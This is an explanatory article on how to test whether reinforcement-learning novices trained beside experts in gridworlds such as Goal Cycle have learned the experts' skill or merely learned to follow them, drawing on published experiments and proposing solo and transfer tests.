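# Do imitation agents learn the expert's skill? Testing them in new environments without experts

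## What is being measured, and where the question came from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that bring it reward. Researchers sometimes train an agent, the *novice*, alongside *experts*, which are agents that already perform the task well. If the novice's reward climbs to the experts' level, it may have learned the task, or it may have learned only to follow an expert, which can earn just as much reward while the expert is present. To find out which, researchers have to test the novice with no expert present, ideally in a new environment.

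### Agents, policies and returns

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the basic setup as a loop. The agent takes an action, and the *environment*, meaning everything outside the agent, returns an observation. The agent uses the observation to update its internal state, which is roughly its memory of what has happened so far. Its *policy* is the rule that turns this state into the next action. Along the way, the agent receives rewards, which are numbers that might be positive for reaching a goal and negative for a mistake. An *episode* is one complete run of the task, and the *return* is the total reward the agent collects in one episode.

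Training changes the policy so that the agent can expect more reward. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the quantity that each of their agents learns to maximise as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r_{t+1} \,\Big|\, s_0\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_0$ the starting state, $r_{t+1}$ the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ a discount factor that makes early rewards count for more than late ones. They set $\gamma$ to 0.993, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for about half as much as an immediate one. The formula counts a reward the same whether the agent earned it by working out the task or by following another agent.

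In the environments considered here, agents see only part of their surroundings, which is called *partial observation*. *Multi-agent gridworlds* (Ndousse, 2020) gives an example from a gridworld, a board of square tiles on which agents turn and step from tile to tile. An agent sees the goal tile to one side and turns left to head for it, but the turn moves the goal out of its field of view. If the agent's policy depends only on what it currently sees, it is unlikely to reach the goal. The usual remedy is a neural network with memory, which retains information from earlier observations in the episode.

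Partial observation also makes other agents worth watching. *Learning Social Learning* (November 2020), an earlier version of the 2021 paper, illustrates this with a novice that cannot see its goal. A nearby expert turns towards the goal, and the novice could use that turn as a cue. The novice sees the expert only as a moving object in its field of view, and has no access to the expert's observations or to a record of its actions. The expert has no incentive to teach, and the novice gains nothing when the expert scores, because each agent collects its own reward.

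Behavioural cloning is another way to learn from an expert. The researcher collects recordings of expert demonstrations and trains the novice, by supervised learning, to reproduce the recorded actions. The expert need not be present during training, but the same doubt arises about what the novice has learned.

### The rules of Goal Cycle

Much of the evidence comes from Goal Cycle, a gridworld built by the machine-learning researcher Kamal Ndousse in 2020. Ordinary maze tasks were poorly suited to the purpose. Ndousse (2020) explains in *Goal cycle environments* that maze experts stand out mostly for searching efficiently, and an onlooker can learn little from that. In Goal Cycle, the expert has knowledge that its movements can reveal.

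The board measures 13 by 13 tiles and has a few goal tiles, typically three, placed at random among obstacles. In the 2021 version, an agent sees a patch of 7 by 7 tiles, and obstacles block its path and its view. The goal tiles look the same, but each has a hidden number, from 0 to $n-1$ for $n$ goals, that fixes the order in which an agent must visit them. The first goal an agent steps on in an episode always gives a reward of +1. After that, each move from goal $x$ to goal $x+1$ gives another +1, and the order returns to the first goal after the last. Stepping on a goal out of order brings a penalty. The experimenter can set its size, and Ndousse and colleagues used −1.5 in 2021.

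Because an agent can enter the cycle at any goal, $n$ goals allow $(n-1)!$ different orders. That makes two orders for three goals, six for four and 24 for five.

An agent alone on a three-goal board steps on a goal and collects +1. Two goals remain, one right and one wrong, and they look the same. If the agent picks at random, it gains 1 or loses 1.5, for an average loss of 0.25. The guess is worth making only because the agent then knows the order, whether or not it guessed right, and can collect +1 at every goal for the rest of the episode. With four goals, the first guess is right only one time in three, the average loss on it rises to about 0.67, and even a right guess leaves the order of the other two goals unknown. An agent that touches one goal and then avoids the rest is sure of a return of 1. Early rewards therefore steer a learner away from the behaviour that earns the most reward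 over a whole episode, which is why Ndousse describes the reward signal as deceptive when the penalty is large.

The same feature makes experts hard to produce. Ndousse therefore trained them first with a small penalty, so that guessing reduced their reward only slightly, and then raised the penalty in stages.

Under these rules, an expert must find the order with as few penalties as possible, remember it, and repeat the circuit until time runs out. The goals move and the order has to be found again in each episode, so an expert cannot rely on a route it memorised in training. Its skill is a procedure for handling a board it has never seen. Even the best possible agent, acting alone, steps on a wrong goal in half of all episodes on a three-goal board. A single early penalty gives the agent information about the order, but incurring the same penalty repeatedly is a sign that it has failed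 to use that information.

In Goal Cycle, the experimenter can also switch on a colour signal. Agents then start out red and turn bluer as they collect rewards, and a penalty turns them red again. Other agents can see the colour, so they could use it to tell which agents have been doing well lately.

### The 2020 proposal

Ndousse developed Goal Cycle during the OpenAI Scholars programme, which paid people from underrepresented groups a stipend to study deep learning for four months and publish an open-source project. OpenAI lists it among the programme's 2020 final projects as "Social Learning in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning", with Natasha Jaques as mentor. The project grew out of an interest in human culture. In the opening post of the series, *Why I'm excited about MARL* (2020), Ndousse argued that humanity's progress since the invention of language came from accumulated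 knowledge, because the brain had too little time to change much.

The closing post, *Social learning in goal navigation tasks* (2020), states the aim as finding circumstances in which novices acquire skills through social learning, meaning from other agents around them. A diagram near the start shows the hoped-for pattern, in which a novice that learns among experts rises to mastery while one that learns alone stays a novice. Ndousse wanted this to happen among independent agents, with no built-in reward for copying and no design feature to encourage it. If social learning still appeared, one could attribute it to the structure of the environment and expect it in similar environments.

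Nobody tells an independent novice whether to learn the expert's skill or just follow the expert, so it learns whatever earns reward. The vertical axis of Ndousse's diagram is skill, but the post's experiments recorded returns with experts present, which a novice could earn either way.

Ndousse acknowledged the gap in the post's last paragraph. The post had used "returns as a stand-in for skill", but an agent could earn high returns by following experts, which takes a much simpler policy than solving the task. Ndousse describes the simple policy as "follow a blue agent". The policy that solves the task begins "find one goal, then another; if the second gave a penalty, …" and needs several more conditions. A follower needs to recognise a blue shape and stay close to it, while an agent that solves the task must run a small experiment, remember the result and act on it.

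As a remedy, Ndousse suggested evaluating the transfer performance of trained novices in solitary environments. The suggestion was a single sentence about future work, and it did not specify what "transfer" should involve. It could mean testing the novice alone in Goal Cycle, since removing the experts already changes what the novice observes. But transfer usually means moving an agent to a task other than the one it trained on, in which case the novice would face an unfamiliar environment as well as the absence of experts. A novice could handle one of these changes and fail at the other. Later the same year, Ndousse and colleagues took up part of the proposal by testing socially trained agents alone.

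### Following, recall and discovery

A novice can earn reward in Goal Cycle in three ways that use different parts of the expert's skill. Suppose a board has four goals, one near each wall, and an expert has worked out that the correct order is north, south, east, west.

*Following* means stepping where the expert steps. The novice can do this without knowing that the goals have an order, but if the expert vanishes after the east goal, the novice has no way to choose its next move.

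*Recall* means repeating, after the expert has left, a solution that the expert showed earlier in the same episode. The novice watched the circuit and now walks north, south, east, west by itself. An expert finds the order, remembers it and repeats it. The novice did only the last two, and on a new board with no expert it would have nothing to remember.

*Discovery* means working out the order alone. The novice tries one goal after another, taking any penalties, narrows down the possible orders, and then repeats the correct circuit. Only discovery uses all of the expert's skill.

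The distinction draws heavily on work by a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which built GoalCycle3D, a three-dimensional relative of Goal Cycle. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Cultural General Intelligence Team, 2022) distinguishes between agents that follow an expert, agents that also remember the path once the expert has gone, and agents that find the path by "experimentation". A peer-reviewed version appeared as *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023). The rules of GoalCycle3D differ slightly from those of Ndousse's Goal Cycle. A wrong goal loses 1 point instead of 1.5, and the correct order earns points in both directions, so with four goals a random choice of order succeeds one time in three instead of one in six. Because of these differences, raw scores from the two environments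 are not comparable.

Recall is the easiest of the three to misread. An agent that keeps scoring after its expert disappears is independent for the rest of that episode, but it may be recalling what the expert did earlier. The *solo score* is therefore a trained agent's return in an episode where no expert is ever present, which rules out recall.

### Four tests

The two changes folded into the 2020 proposal, taking away the expert and changing the environment, give four possible tests of a trained novice.

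| | Familiar environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert present** | The usual training condition. Following, recall and discovery can all earn reward. | Following still works if the novice can read the cues of an expert in a place it does not know. |
| **Expert absent throughout** | Following and recall have nothing to work from. A method that fits only the training task can still succeed. | The novice needs a method of discovery that works beyond the training task. |

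Every episode of Goal Cycle has a new layout, so a "familiar" environment here means another layout drawn from the same family, with the same number of goals. The three new environments that Ndousse and colleagues chose differ in more than layout. One is Goal Cycle with four goals, where the agents had trained with three. The other two, Four Rooms (17 by 17 tiles) and Maze (19 by 19), each have a single goal hidden behind walls. Testing an agent in a new environment with no further training there is called *zero-shot transfer*.

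The follower already fails on an empty board, but changing the environment is still useful because an agent that succeeds there may have learned only a narrow trick. With three goals there are only two possible orders, and one wrong step is enough to show which is correct. An agent could master that board with a single rule, which is to carry on if the second goal gives a reward and go round the other way if it does not. This rule counts as discovery on three goals but is no use on four, where the agent has to keep track of several possibilities at once. A solo test with four goals can therefore distinguish the trick from a more general method. Four Rooms and Maze test whether an agent can search, but they are less informative on this point because they contain no order to find.

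When an expert is present in the new environment, a high score shows that the agent can identify a competent stranger and use its cues, as people do on guided tours. This skill is useful, and Ndousse and colleagues treat it as one of the main benefits of social learning. But the score does not show what the agent could do without an expert.

Solo scores can also mislead. The first goal reached in Goal Cycle always gives a reward, so an agent that touches one tile and stops scores 1, which makes 1 a better baseline for no skill than 0. On a three-goal board, an agent that blindly picks one of the two orders will be right half the time, so the score has to be averaged over many episodes. A poor solo score in a new environment is hard to interpret without the expert's solo score there. If the expert also fails on the four-goal board, the novice's failure does not show that it lacks any skill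 the expert has.

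## Why a novice can earn an expert's reward without the expert's skill

An agent's return depends on its policy, but also on the environment and on who else is acting there. Let $J(\pi, E, X)$ be the average return of policy $\pi$ in environment $E$ with the other agents $X$ present. A researcher who trains a novice beside an expert, and sees their returns converge, has observed that

$$J(\pi_{\text{novice}}, E, \text{expert}) \approx J(\pi_{\text{expert}}, E, \text{novice})$$

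Whether the novice has the expert's skill depends on two other numbers, the novice's solo score $J(\pi_{\text{novice}}, E, \varnothing)$ and the expert's solo score $J(\pi_{\text{expert}}, E, \varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ means that no other agent is present. The solo scores can be far apart even when the first two numbers are equal.

One reason is that the expert is a source of information. *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (Borsa, Munos and colleagues, 2017) splits what the novice observes into a part that it can influence, such as its own position, and a part that it cannot, which includes the expert. If the expert's policy is fixed, the expert is part of the novice's environment. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024) treats other agents with fixed policies in the same way. The novice can rely on the expert for directions, and removing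 the expert changes the environment the novice trained in, whereas an expert that never relied on a companion performs just as well alone.

The other reason is that training covers only some of the situations an agent could meet. A policy determines what the agent does after any sequence of observations, including whole episodes without an expert. If an expert takes part in every training episode, those sequences hardly ever come up, so reward has almost no effect on what the policy does in them. Two policies can therefore behave identically throughout training but very differently without an expert.

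A novice can earn more than the expert by doing less of the task. Ndousse and colleagues saw novices wait while an expert stepped on goals to find the right order, then join in once the order was clear. The expert incurred the penalties for exploring, so the novices had higher returns.

Govoni and Romanczuk (2026), in *Social-spatial dependencies for learning visual navigation*, give recent evidence that a score can be a poor guide to how an agent navigates. They trained simulated agents to find a hidden patch in a square arena, using the walls as landmarks. Up to five other agents shared the arena, some walking straight to the patch and some wandering. After training, the researchers timed each agent alone and again with another agent standing on the patch. Some agents took clearly different paths in the two tests even though their times differed little, so a small time difference does not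 establish that an agent navigates independently. The researchers also found hybrids, which navigated by the walls for most of the way but needed to see another agent to reach the patch itself. The agents were trained with an evolutionary algorithm instead of reinforcement learning, but the same problem arises because selection acted only on performance.

### Four agents in four tests

Suppose four agents have trained on a single board with three goals that never move, unlike those in Goal Cycle. The *follower* goes where the expert goes. The *memoriser* has memorised one route and ignores everyone else. The *discoverer* works out the order of the goals by trial and error, using a method that still works when there are more goals. The *expert* also works out the order, but its method works only for three goals.

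The new environment is a board with four goals in different places. In the tests with an expert, each agent has a companion that has mastered the board used in that test. The returns below are invented, and the maximum is 10.

| Agent | Familiar board, expert present | Familiar board, no expert | New board, expert present | New board, no expert |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Follower | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
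| Memoriser | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Discoverer | 10 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Expert | 10 | 10 | 4 | 4 |

On the familiar board with an expert present, all four agents look the same. Removing the expert distinguishes the follower from the other three, because it scores a point for its first goal and then has nobody to follow. The memoriser still scores 10, so a researcher who ran only these two tests would wrongly conclude that it had learned the expert's skill.

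Changing the board while leaving an expert in place has the opposite effect. The memoriser walks its old route, happens to cross one goal and scores 1, while the follower scores 10 again. Each change lowers the score of only one of these two agents, so a test of skill needs both changes. Making them together gives both agents a score of 1, so the researcher also needs to test each change separately to find out which fault an agent has. The discoverer and the expert differ only on the new board.

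DeepMind's *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* warns that an agent trained without enough variety can memorise the best route and ignore an expert at test time.

A novice may also earn a high reward alongside an expert without any help from it, so reward alone can't show whether the novice followed the expert. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025), novices that could see an expert scored 14.4 on average, or 15.4 with an extra training objective, compared with the expert's 15.8. Control agents that never saw the expert did about as well, so the score for cultural transmission was close to zero.

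### The expert's solo profile

The discoverer beats the expert on the new board by 8 to 4. It is the better agent, but the result is evidence that its skill is a different one. "The same skill" ought to mean that the novice, acting alone, does well where the expert does well alone and badly where the expert does badly. For a set of environments $E_1, \dots, E_m$, the expert's *solo profile* is the list

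$$\big(J(\pi_{\text{expert}}, E_1, \varnothing), \dots, J(\pi_{\text{expert}}, E_m, \varnothing)\big)$$

and the novice should match it entry by entry, including the low entries.

Real experts can score low in new environments. When Ndousse and colleagues moved their three-goal experts to a board with four goals, the experts repeatedly stepped on wrong goals and received large negative scores. They also did poorly in Maze. A novice that had acquired exactly their skill should fail in both places, so one that succeeds has learned something different or something more.

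It may seem perverse to ask a novice to reproduce failures. For someone who wants to put the agent to work, it is, and a high solo score is the thing to look for. But for someone asking whether a skill passed from expert to novice, failures are often the better evidence, because any competent agent will succeed on easy boards. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) makes this point about image classifiers and people: when both are usually right, their few errors reveal most about whether they use the same strategy. The paper proposes a measure called error consistency, which can be written as

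$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

For a novice and an expert, $p_{\text{obs}}$ would be the share of boards on which both succeed or both fail, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ the share expected if their successes were unrelated. If each agent solved 90 of 100 boards, for example, $p_{\text{exp}}$ would be 0.82. If they failed on the same ten boards, $\kappa$ would be 1. If they failed on entirely different boards, they would agree on only 80 and $\kappa$ would be about −0.11, although their average scores would be the same in both cases.

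Using error consistency this way is only a suggestion. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that the measure is undefined when neither party makes an error, and that it cannot be high when their accuracies differ substantially. The test set would therefore need to include boards that the expert fails. Because luck affects scores in Goal Cycle, a researcher would also need to compare averages over many runs of each board.

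A more lenient standard would require only that the novice do at least as well as the expert wherever the expert does well. It would pass a novice that learned the expert's skill and improved on it, but also any other strong agent, however it learned. The strict standard can also pass a novice that lacks the expert's skill, because two different methods may happen to fail on the same boards. A matching profile is good evidence of a shared skill, but it does not prove that the two policies are the same.

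### When reward can teach a novice to use an expert

So far the argument has assumed that a novice gains something from an expert's presence. Sometimes it gains nothing. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the DeepMind team argue that reward alone cannot teach an agent to learn from an expert under three conditions:

- The setting is *fully observed*, so the agent sees everything that determines its reward, including the correct order of the goals.
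- The agent is *tabular*. It stores a separate value for every action in every state, and what it learns about one state has no effect on its values for similar states.
- The expert's behaviour has no effect on the novice's reward.

An agent can learn from an expert only if it receives reward in states where the expert's behaviour matters. But under full observation, those states already contain all the information the expert could supply.

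The split that Borsa and colleagues make between the expert and the rest of the state allows a more detailed check. Let $c$ be everything that bears on the task and $e$ what the expert is doing. The correct table entry $Q(c,e,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and acts as well as possible afterwards:

$$Q(c,e,a) = R(c,a) + \gamma \sum_{c'} P(c' \mid c,a) \sum_{e'} P(e' \mid e)\, \max_{a'} Q(c',e',a')$$

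We can compute the values by starting with a table of zeros and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. After the first pass, each entry equals the immediate reward $R(c,a)$, which does not depend on $e$. If the entries after one pass do not depend on $e$, the sum over $e'$ reduces to a sum of probabilities, which is 1, so the entries after the next pass do not depend on $e$ either. The passes converge on the correct values, which therefore do not depend on the expert. An agent with those values has no reason to act differently when an expert is near.

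This result concerns what agents can learn from reward, so it does not cover copying that a designer builds in. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) gave tabular learners fixed rules for using an expert. One rule biased a learner's choices towards the expert's position, and another added a bonus to the value of actions the expert took. While the expert was present, learners with either rule earned more reward than learners without an expert.

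Goal Cycle breaks the condition of full observation, because the six possible orders of a four-goal board all look the same to an agent that has just arrived. This is called *state aliasing*. An agent without an expert must pick one action for all six cases, whereas an agent that watches an expert can let its action depend on the expert's movements $m$. If $\theta$ is the hidden order and $Q_\theta(a)$ the value of action $a$ under that order, then for a single choice

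$$\sum_m p(m)\, \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[Q_\theta(a) \mid m\big] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[Q_\theta(a)\big]$$

The left side can never be smaller, because the agent can ignore $m$. In Ndousse's version with four goals, guessing the second goal loses 0.67 points on average. Following an expert that already knows the order earns 1 point, so the agent gains 1.67 points from the expert on that move alone.

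Borsa and colleagues tested novices in a gridworld of two rooms, with the reward in one of eight corners. A novice that could see the reward ended up equally good with or without an expert, but one that couldn't see it did clearly better beside an expert than alone. These novices used neural networks instead of tables, so in a task this simple, full observation seems to be enough to make an expert useless.

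A neural network does not meet the tabular condition because it uses the same parameters in every state, so a rule it learns on one board can carry over to others. This makes discovery on new boards possible, but it also helps the agent follow others there, since "follow a blue agent" works on any board with a competent blue agent.

Partial observation gives reward a way to favour novices that use the expert, but following can satisfy it as well as discovery can. Nor does it guarantee that the novice will learn anything from the expert. Ndousse and colleagues explain why with a common training method, the policy gradient, which changes the policy's parameters $\phi$ in the direction

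$$\nabla_\phi J = \sum_t \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)\, R_t$$

where $R_t$ is the discounted reward still to come after step $t$. Imagine a novice that watches an expert unlock a door but earns no reward in that episode. Every $R_t$ is zero, so the update is zero, and the demonstration leaves no trace. Ndousse and colleagues therefore gave their novices a second training objective, which was to predict the next observation. To predict well, a novice has to take account of how the expert moves, even in episodes without reward.

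### Three readings of a low solo score

A novice that scores 10 beside an expert and 1 alone cannot, or does not, do the task by itself. For many practical purposes, that is all we need to know. But the low solo score is weaker evidence about what the novice has learned, because it has at least three possible explanations.

The novice may not have learned the skill at all. When Borsa and colleagues removed the expert from a nine-room gridworld, their novice went only for goals already in view. Otherwise it stayed in its starting room, waiting for the expert. It had crossed the same rooms behind the expert, but had not retained their layout because it didn't need to. Caution is unlikely to explain this, because the task had no wrong goals to step on. Sometimes only part of the skill is missing. Govoni and Romanczuk's hybrids, for example, could find their own way until they came near the patch.

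**The novice may have learned to avoid risk when alone.** Ndousse and colleagues tracked one novice's solo score on three-goal boards while it trained with experts. The score was good at first, then fell after about 500,000 episodes. They observed that the agent had come to follow experts and to avoid exploring without them, which they call "a safe but conservative strategy".

Under the rules of Goal Cycle, reward could teach an agent to wait for an expert. Guessing at the second goal loses points on average, while waiting for an expert to reveal the order only takes time, so waiting can be the better choice when an expert is present. An agent that keeps waiting when it is alone gives up all the reward in the rest of the episode. This habit may be a case of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

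The falling score does not show whether the agent can still discover the order but no longer does so, or whether it lost that ability through further training. Avoidance also has other causes. In *Social learning in goal navigation tasks*, Ndousse reports that novices learned to avoid goal tiles after the first one whether or not they trained with experts. To investigate, we suggest that the experimenter steer the agent over the first few goals, penalties included, and then hand back control. If the agent completes the circuit from there, it can use information that it would not have gathered itself.

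A network that has always trained with an expert in view may behave erratically without one because the absence is an unfamiliar input, even if the network has learned how to find the order. DeepMind's *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* raises a closely related possibility: an agent's behaviour may depend on another agent being present, but not on the information that agent provides. The paper also reports individual neurons in its agents' memory whose activity differed sharply depending on whether the expert was there. So the expert's absence does change the network's internal state, but this does not show that the change disrupts a skill.

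Another suggestion is to replace the expert with an agent that wanders at random. If the novice's score recovers, the novice needed the presence of another agent, not the expert's information. If the score stays low, the test is largely inconclusive, because a novice that follows other agents would probably follow the random one too.

A high solo score on a new board is easier to interpret. The novice can earn it only if it has a method that works there, uses that method, and can perform without other agents present.

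### Solo practice and relearning

Letting the novice practise alone is the obvious remedy for both risk avoidance and unfamiliar input. Borsa and colleagues hid the expert with a probability that rose from 0.25 to 1 over training, and the resulting agent could do the task without the expert. Ndousse and colleagues switched the novice whose solo score was falling to a mix of 75% solo episodes and 25% episodes with experts. It kept its ability to act alone and still used experts when they were available.

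Cook and colleagues faded the expert out within a single episode, which they divided into $K$ attempts at the same task. On attempt $k$, counting from 0, the novice sees the expert at each step with probability

$$p_{\text{obs}} = 1 - \frac{k}{K-1}$$

With five attempts, that gives 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The novice makes its last attempt alone, but the expert has already shown it the task. The novice can therefore succeed by recall, so its return on that attempt is not a solo score.

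Solo practice also makes it harder to tell where a skill came from, because a novice that does well afterwards may have learned from the expert, the practice, or both. The natural control is an agent with the same practice but no expert. Ndousse and colleagues trained some agents entirely alone, and these never found the full strategy, so solo practice by itself does not explain their novice's success.

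Another way to look for a hidden skill is to measure how quickly it returns. The experimenter would train the novice and an untrained agent separately in the same environment, with no expert present, and count the episodes each needs to reach the expert's solo score. If the untrained agent took 400,000 episodes and the novice 100,000 (invented numbers), the novice would probably have kept something useful from its time with the expert. That might only be the ability to steer and to recognise a goal, so a fair test needs a third agent that has learned to move around the same gridworld without ever facing the ordering problem. In Goal Cycle, the penalty would also have to start low, or the untrained agent might never reach that score. A novice with a strong habit of avoiding goals could relearn more slowly than the untrained agent learns.

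This comparison is a suggestion for novices that learn from reward alone. Keßler and colleagues ran a similar one with their built-in copying rules, in 1,000 simulated runs on a 10-by-10 grid. Learners spent ten episodes with an expert and then ten without it, learning throughout. A comparison group learned alone for all twenty episodes, so it already had ten episodes of experience when the expert left. This makes it a harder baseline to beat than an untrained agent.

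Two kinds of learner followed the rule of moving towards the expert. One stored only the values of actions, while the other also built a map of where each move led and used it to plan. Both earned more than the lone learners while the expert was there. After the expert left, the learners without a map fell below lone learners of the same type. Those with a map kept improving and overtook even the learners that had matched the expert during training.

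Keßler and colleagues could also compare the learners' stored values with the expert's directly, because the tables line up entry by entry. At the end of the run, the copiers without a map had values no closer to the expert's than those of agents that had never seen an expert. According to the researchers, these copiers had spent the first ten episodes on the expert's route, so they had learned little about the rest of the grid and had no map from which to work it out.

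## Experiments that measure reward while experts are present

Measuring a novice's reward while an expert is present can show whether the expert helps the novice at all, and sometimes which information the novice relies on. But this reward alone isn't enough to tell whether the novice is following the expert or has discovered for itself how to earn the reward.

### A scripted expert that knows the goal

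Borsa and colleagues released their first results in 2017 and published a longer version in 2019. Their expert was a script that was always given the goal's location. When it reached the goal, it reappeared at a random spot and set off again, so a novice that had lost sight of it had more chances to watch. The novices learned with A3C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and earned reward only for reaching the goal themselves. The researchers scored them by the number of steps they took, with fewer being better.

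In the first experiments, the novice saw the whole board from above. The researchers varied whether it could see the goal and whether an expert was present. In the two-room gridworld, novices that could see the goal learned no faster with an expert than without. When the goal was hidden, novices with and without an expert improved at the same rate for a while, and then those with an expert did better. A lone novice's best strategy was to visit all eight corners by a short route, but a novice with an expert could infer the right corner, or at least the right room, from the expert's movements.

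The expert mattered more as the researchers added rooms and the tour grew longer. With four rooms and a hidden goal, novices working alone sometimes failed to finish. Novices that had learned to use the expert in smaller layouts could complete the four-room task almost from the start.

Borsa and colleagues then limited the novice's view to a room-sized window around itself, so it had to keep up with the expert to benefit from it. In the larger layouts, novices with an expert did as well as, or slightly better than, lone novices that could see the goal whenever it came into view. Hiding the goal from the novices with an expert didn't affect how well they did, so they probably weren't using their own view of it. The researchers concluded that these novices had learned to use only the expert's behaviour. The trained novices' behaviour supported this conclusion, since they looked for the expert,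 moved close to it and followed it to the goal.

This comparison gives evidence that the novices follow the expert, without requiring the expert to be removed. The same novices also used an expert to find unfamiliar goals in the nine-room layout where they could not find their way without one.

The novice could follow the expert without copying its individual moves. In one variation, only the novice could move diagonally, and it did so more than half the time, often because this gave it a better route.

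The researchers made a novice independent by hiding the expert more and more often over four stages. The first stage lasted 250,000 steps, a quarter of the usual training time for one layout. They give no solo score for the resulting agent, so it is unclear how well it did compared with the expert, or with a novice that had practised alone for as long.

The 2019 version adds an experiment with a simulated four-legged walker. The walker first trained in a single room where only the expert could see the goal, and then in two rooms where both could see it. It stayed close to the expert and began earning reward much sooner than a walker trained without one. By the end of training, though, the two walkers performed equally well without an expert present.

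In *Social learning in goal navigation tasks*, Ndousse summarises the work of Borsa and colleagues as showing that experts can make learning easier but do not improve a novice's final skill. That is true of the walker and of the novices that saw the whole board, including the goal. When the goal was hidden, experts did improve the novices' final performance, but the researchers measured it while the novices were still following an expert. This counts as an improvement in skill only if skill includes the ability to use an expert.

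### Cluttered mazes and hidden goals

Ndousse's own experiments, described in the same 2020 post, used experts trained by reinforcement learning. In the first experiment, agents searched for a goal among obstacles, reappeared at a random spot after reaching it, and continued until time ran out. Ndousse compared novices learning alone with novices learning beside two experts, averaging five trials of each. The experts made no difference to how well the novices learned.

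The post offers two explanations. Novices may have spent too little time near the experts to learn from them, or the task may have been so easy to learn by trial and error that they had no need to. We can't tell from the experiment which is right. Keeping the agents closer together might help if the first explanation is right, but not if the second is.

The second experiment used Goal Cycle, where agents must find the order in which to visit a set of goals. Ndousse hid the goals from the novice but not from the two experts. The novice learned to follow the experts reliably but, according to Ndousse, could not reach their level. Because it could not see the goals, it had little opportunity to do anything but follow. The result shows that reward alone can teach following, but not whether a novice would choose to follow if it could also solve the task on its own.

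Ndousse suggested using four or more goals to stop novices from avoiding every goal after the first. The experimenter could then set the penalty so that even imperfect strategies gained something from visiting several goals, which would give novices more rewards to associate with the experts' behaviour. Ndousse and colleagues instead kept three goals in training in the 2021 paper and changed what the novices learned from.

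### Why an episode without reward teaches nothing

*Multi-agent Social Reinforcement Learning Improves Generalization* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of that paper, details the locked-door example, in which a novice watches an expert and learns nothing. The only reward is at a goal behind the door. Let $\tilde{s}$ be the moment when the novice sees the door open, which it would rarely cause by acting at random.

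After an episode of $T$ steps, a policy-gradient method looks back at each action the novice took and calculates the discounted reward that came after it:

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t-1}\, r_{t'}$$

Suppose the novice reaches the goal at step 50 and receives a reward of 1. With $\gamma = 0.993$, $R_{10}$ is $0.993^{39}$, or about 0.76. The method then changes the network to make the action at step 10 more likely when the novice sees the same things again. If those things included the expert, the update can link the expert's behaviour to a useful action.

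If the novice never reaches the goal, every $r_{t'}$ is zero, so every $R_t$ is zero and the policy gradient vanishes, even for the moment when the door opened. The expert's success doesn't change this, because only the expert receives the reward for it.

Q-learning, which learns the value of each action instead of adjusting the policy directly, has a similar problem. It trains the network to reduce the squared error

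$$\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)^2$$

At the start of training, the network's values are small random numbers. Reducing the error ties the value of each state to the value of the next one, so the network learns a little about which states follow which. But as the novice keeps earning no reward, all the values shrink towards zero. When the novice then sees the open door, the error is $(0 - Q(\tilde{s},a))^2$, and the network can reduce it by outputting zero there too, without representing how the door came to be open.

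In Goal Cycle, the first goal an agent reaches always gives a reward, so the reasoning from the door example applies only to the rest of the episode. $R_t$ includes only future reward, so if a novice touches one goal and then avoids the others, $R_t$ is zero at every later step. The novice could watch an expert complete the circuit during those steps.

The novices in these experiments learned with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that compares the reward after each action with the network's estimate of that reward. While that estimate is wrong, even an unrewarded step can change the policy. Once the network correctly predicts no further reward, those steps give the policy no more signal.

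### Learning from prediction

To give the novice its second training objective, Ndousse and colleagues added an output to the network that predicts the next observation $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ from the current observation and action. They then trained the network to reduce the average absolute error:

$$L^{\text{aux}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \big|\, s_{t+1} - \hat{s}_{t+1} \big|$$

In Goal Cycle, the observation is a 27-by-27-pixel image. In the door example, a network that predicts a closed door gets some of the pixels wrong when the expert opens it. This error produces a gradient even though the novice earned no reward. The prediction output shares its first layers and its memory with the policy, so the gradient also changes those shared parts.

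The full training objective combines this *auxiliary loss* with the usual terms of PPO:

$$L = L^{\pi} + 0.1\,L^{V} + 3\,L^{\text{aux}} - 0.00001\,L^{\text{ent}}$$

Here $L^{\pi}$ trains the policy to earn reward, $L^{V}$ trains the network's estimate of future reward, and $L^{\text{ent}}$ is a small bonus for varied behaviour.

Prediction leads the network to learn features that track the expert, but no term in the objective directly rewards the novice for approaching or copying it. Reward then determines whether the policy uses those features. They would help a novice that infers the order of the goals by watching, but they would also help one that simply follows the expert. Predicting one step ahead probably especially helps the follower, since it mainly needs to know where the expert will go next.

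### Five runs beside the experts

The main training experiment in the 2021 paper compared four kinds of novice on three-goal boards. The researchers trained each kind five times with different random seeds, which determined the network's starting weights and the boards it encountered. The novices in the last row of the table learned to reproduce the current observation instead of predicting the next one.

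| Experts present in training | Auxiliary loss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | Predict next observation | All five runs stopped after one goal, for a return of at most 1 |
| Yes | None (plain PPO) | All five runs stopped after one goal, for a return of at most 1 |
| Yes | Predict next observation | Highest returns; most runs exceeded the experts |
| Yes | Reproduce current observation | Better than plain PPO, but lower returns than with next-observation prediction |

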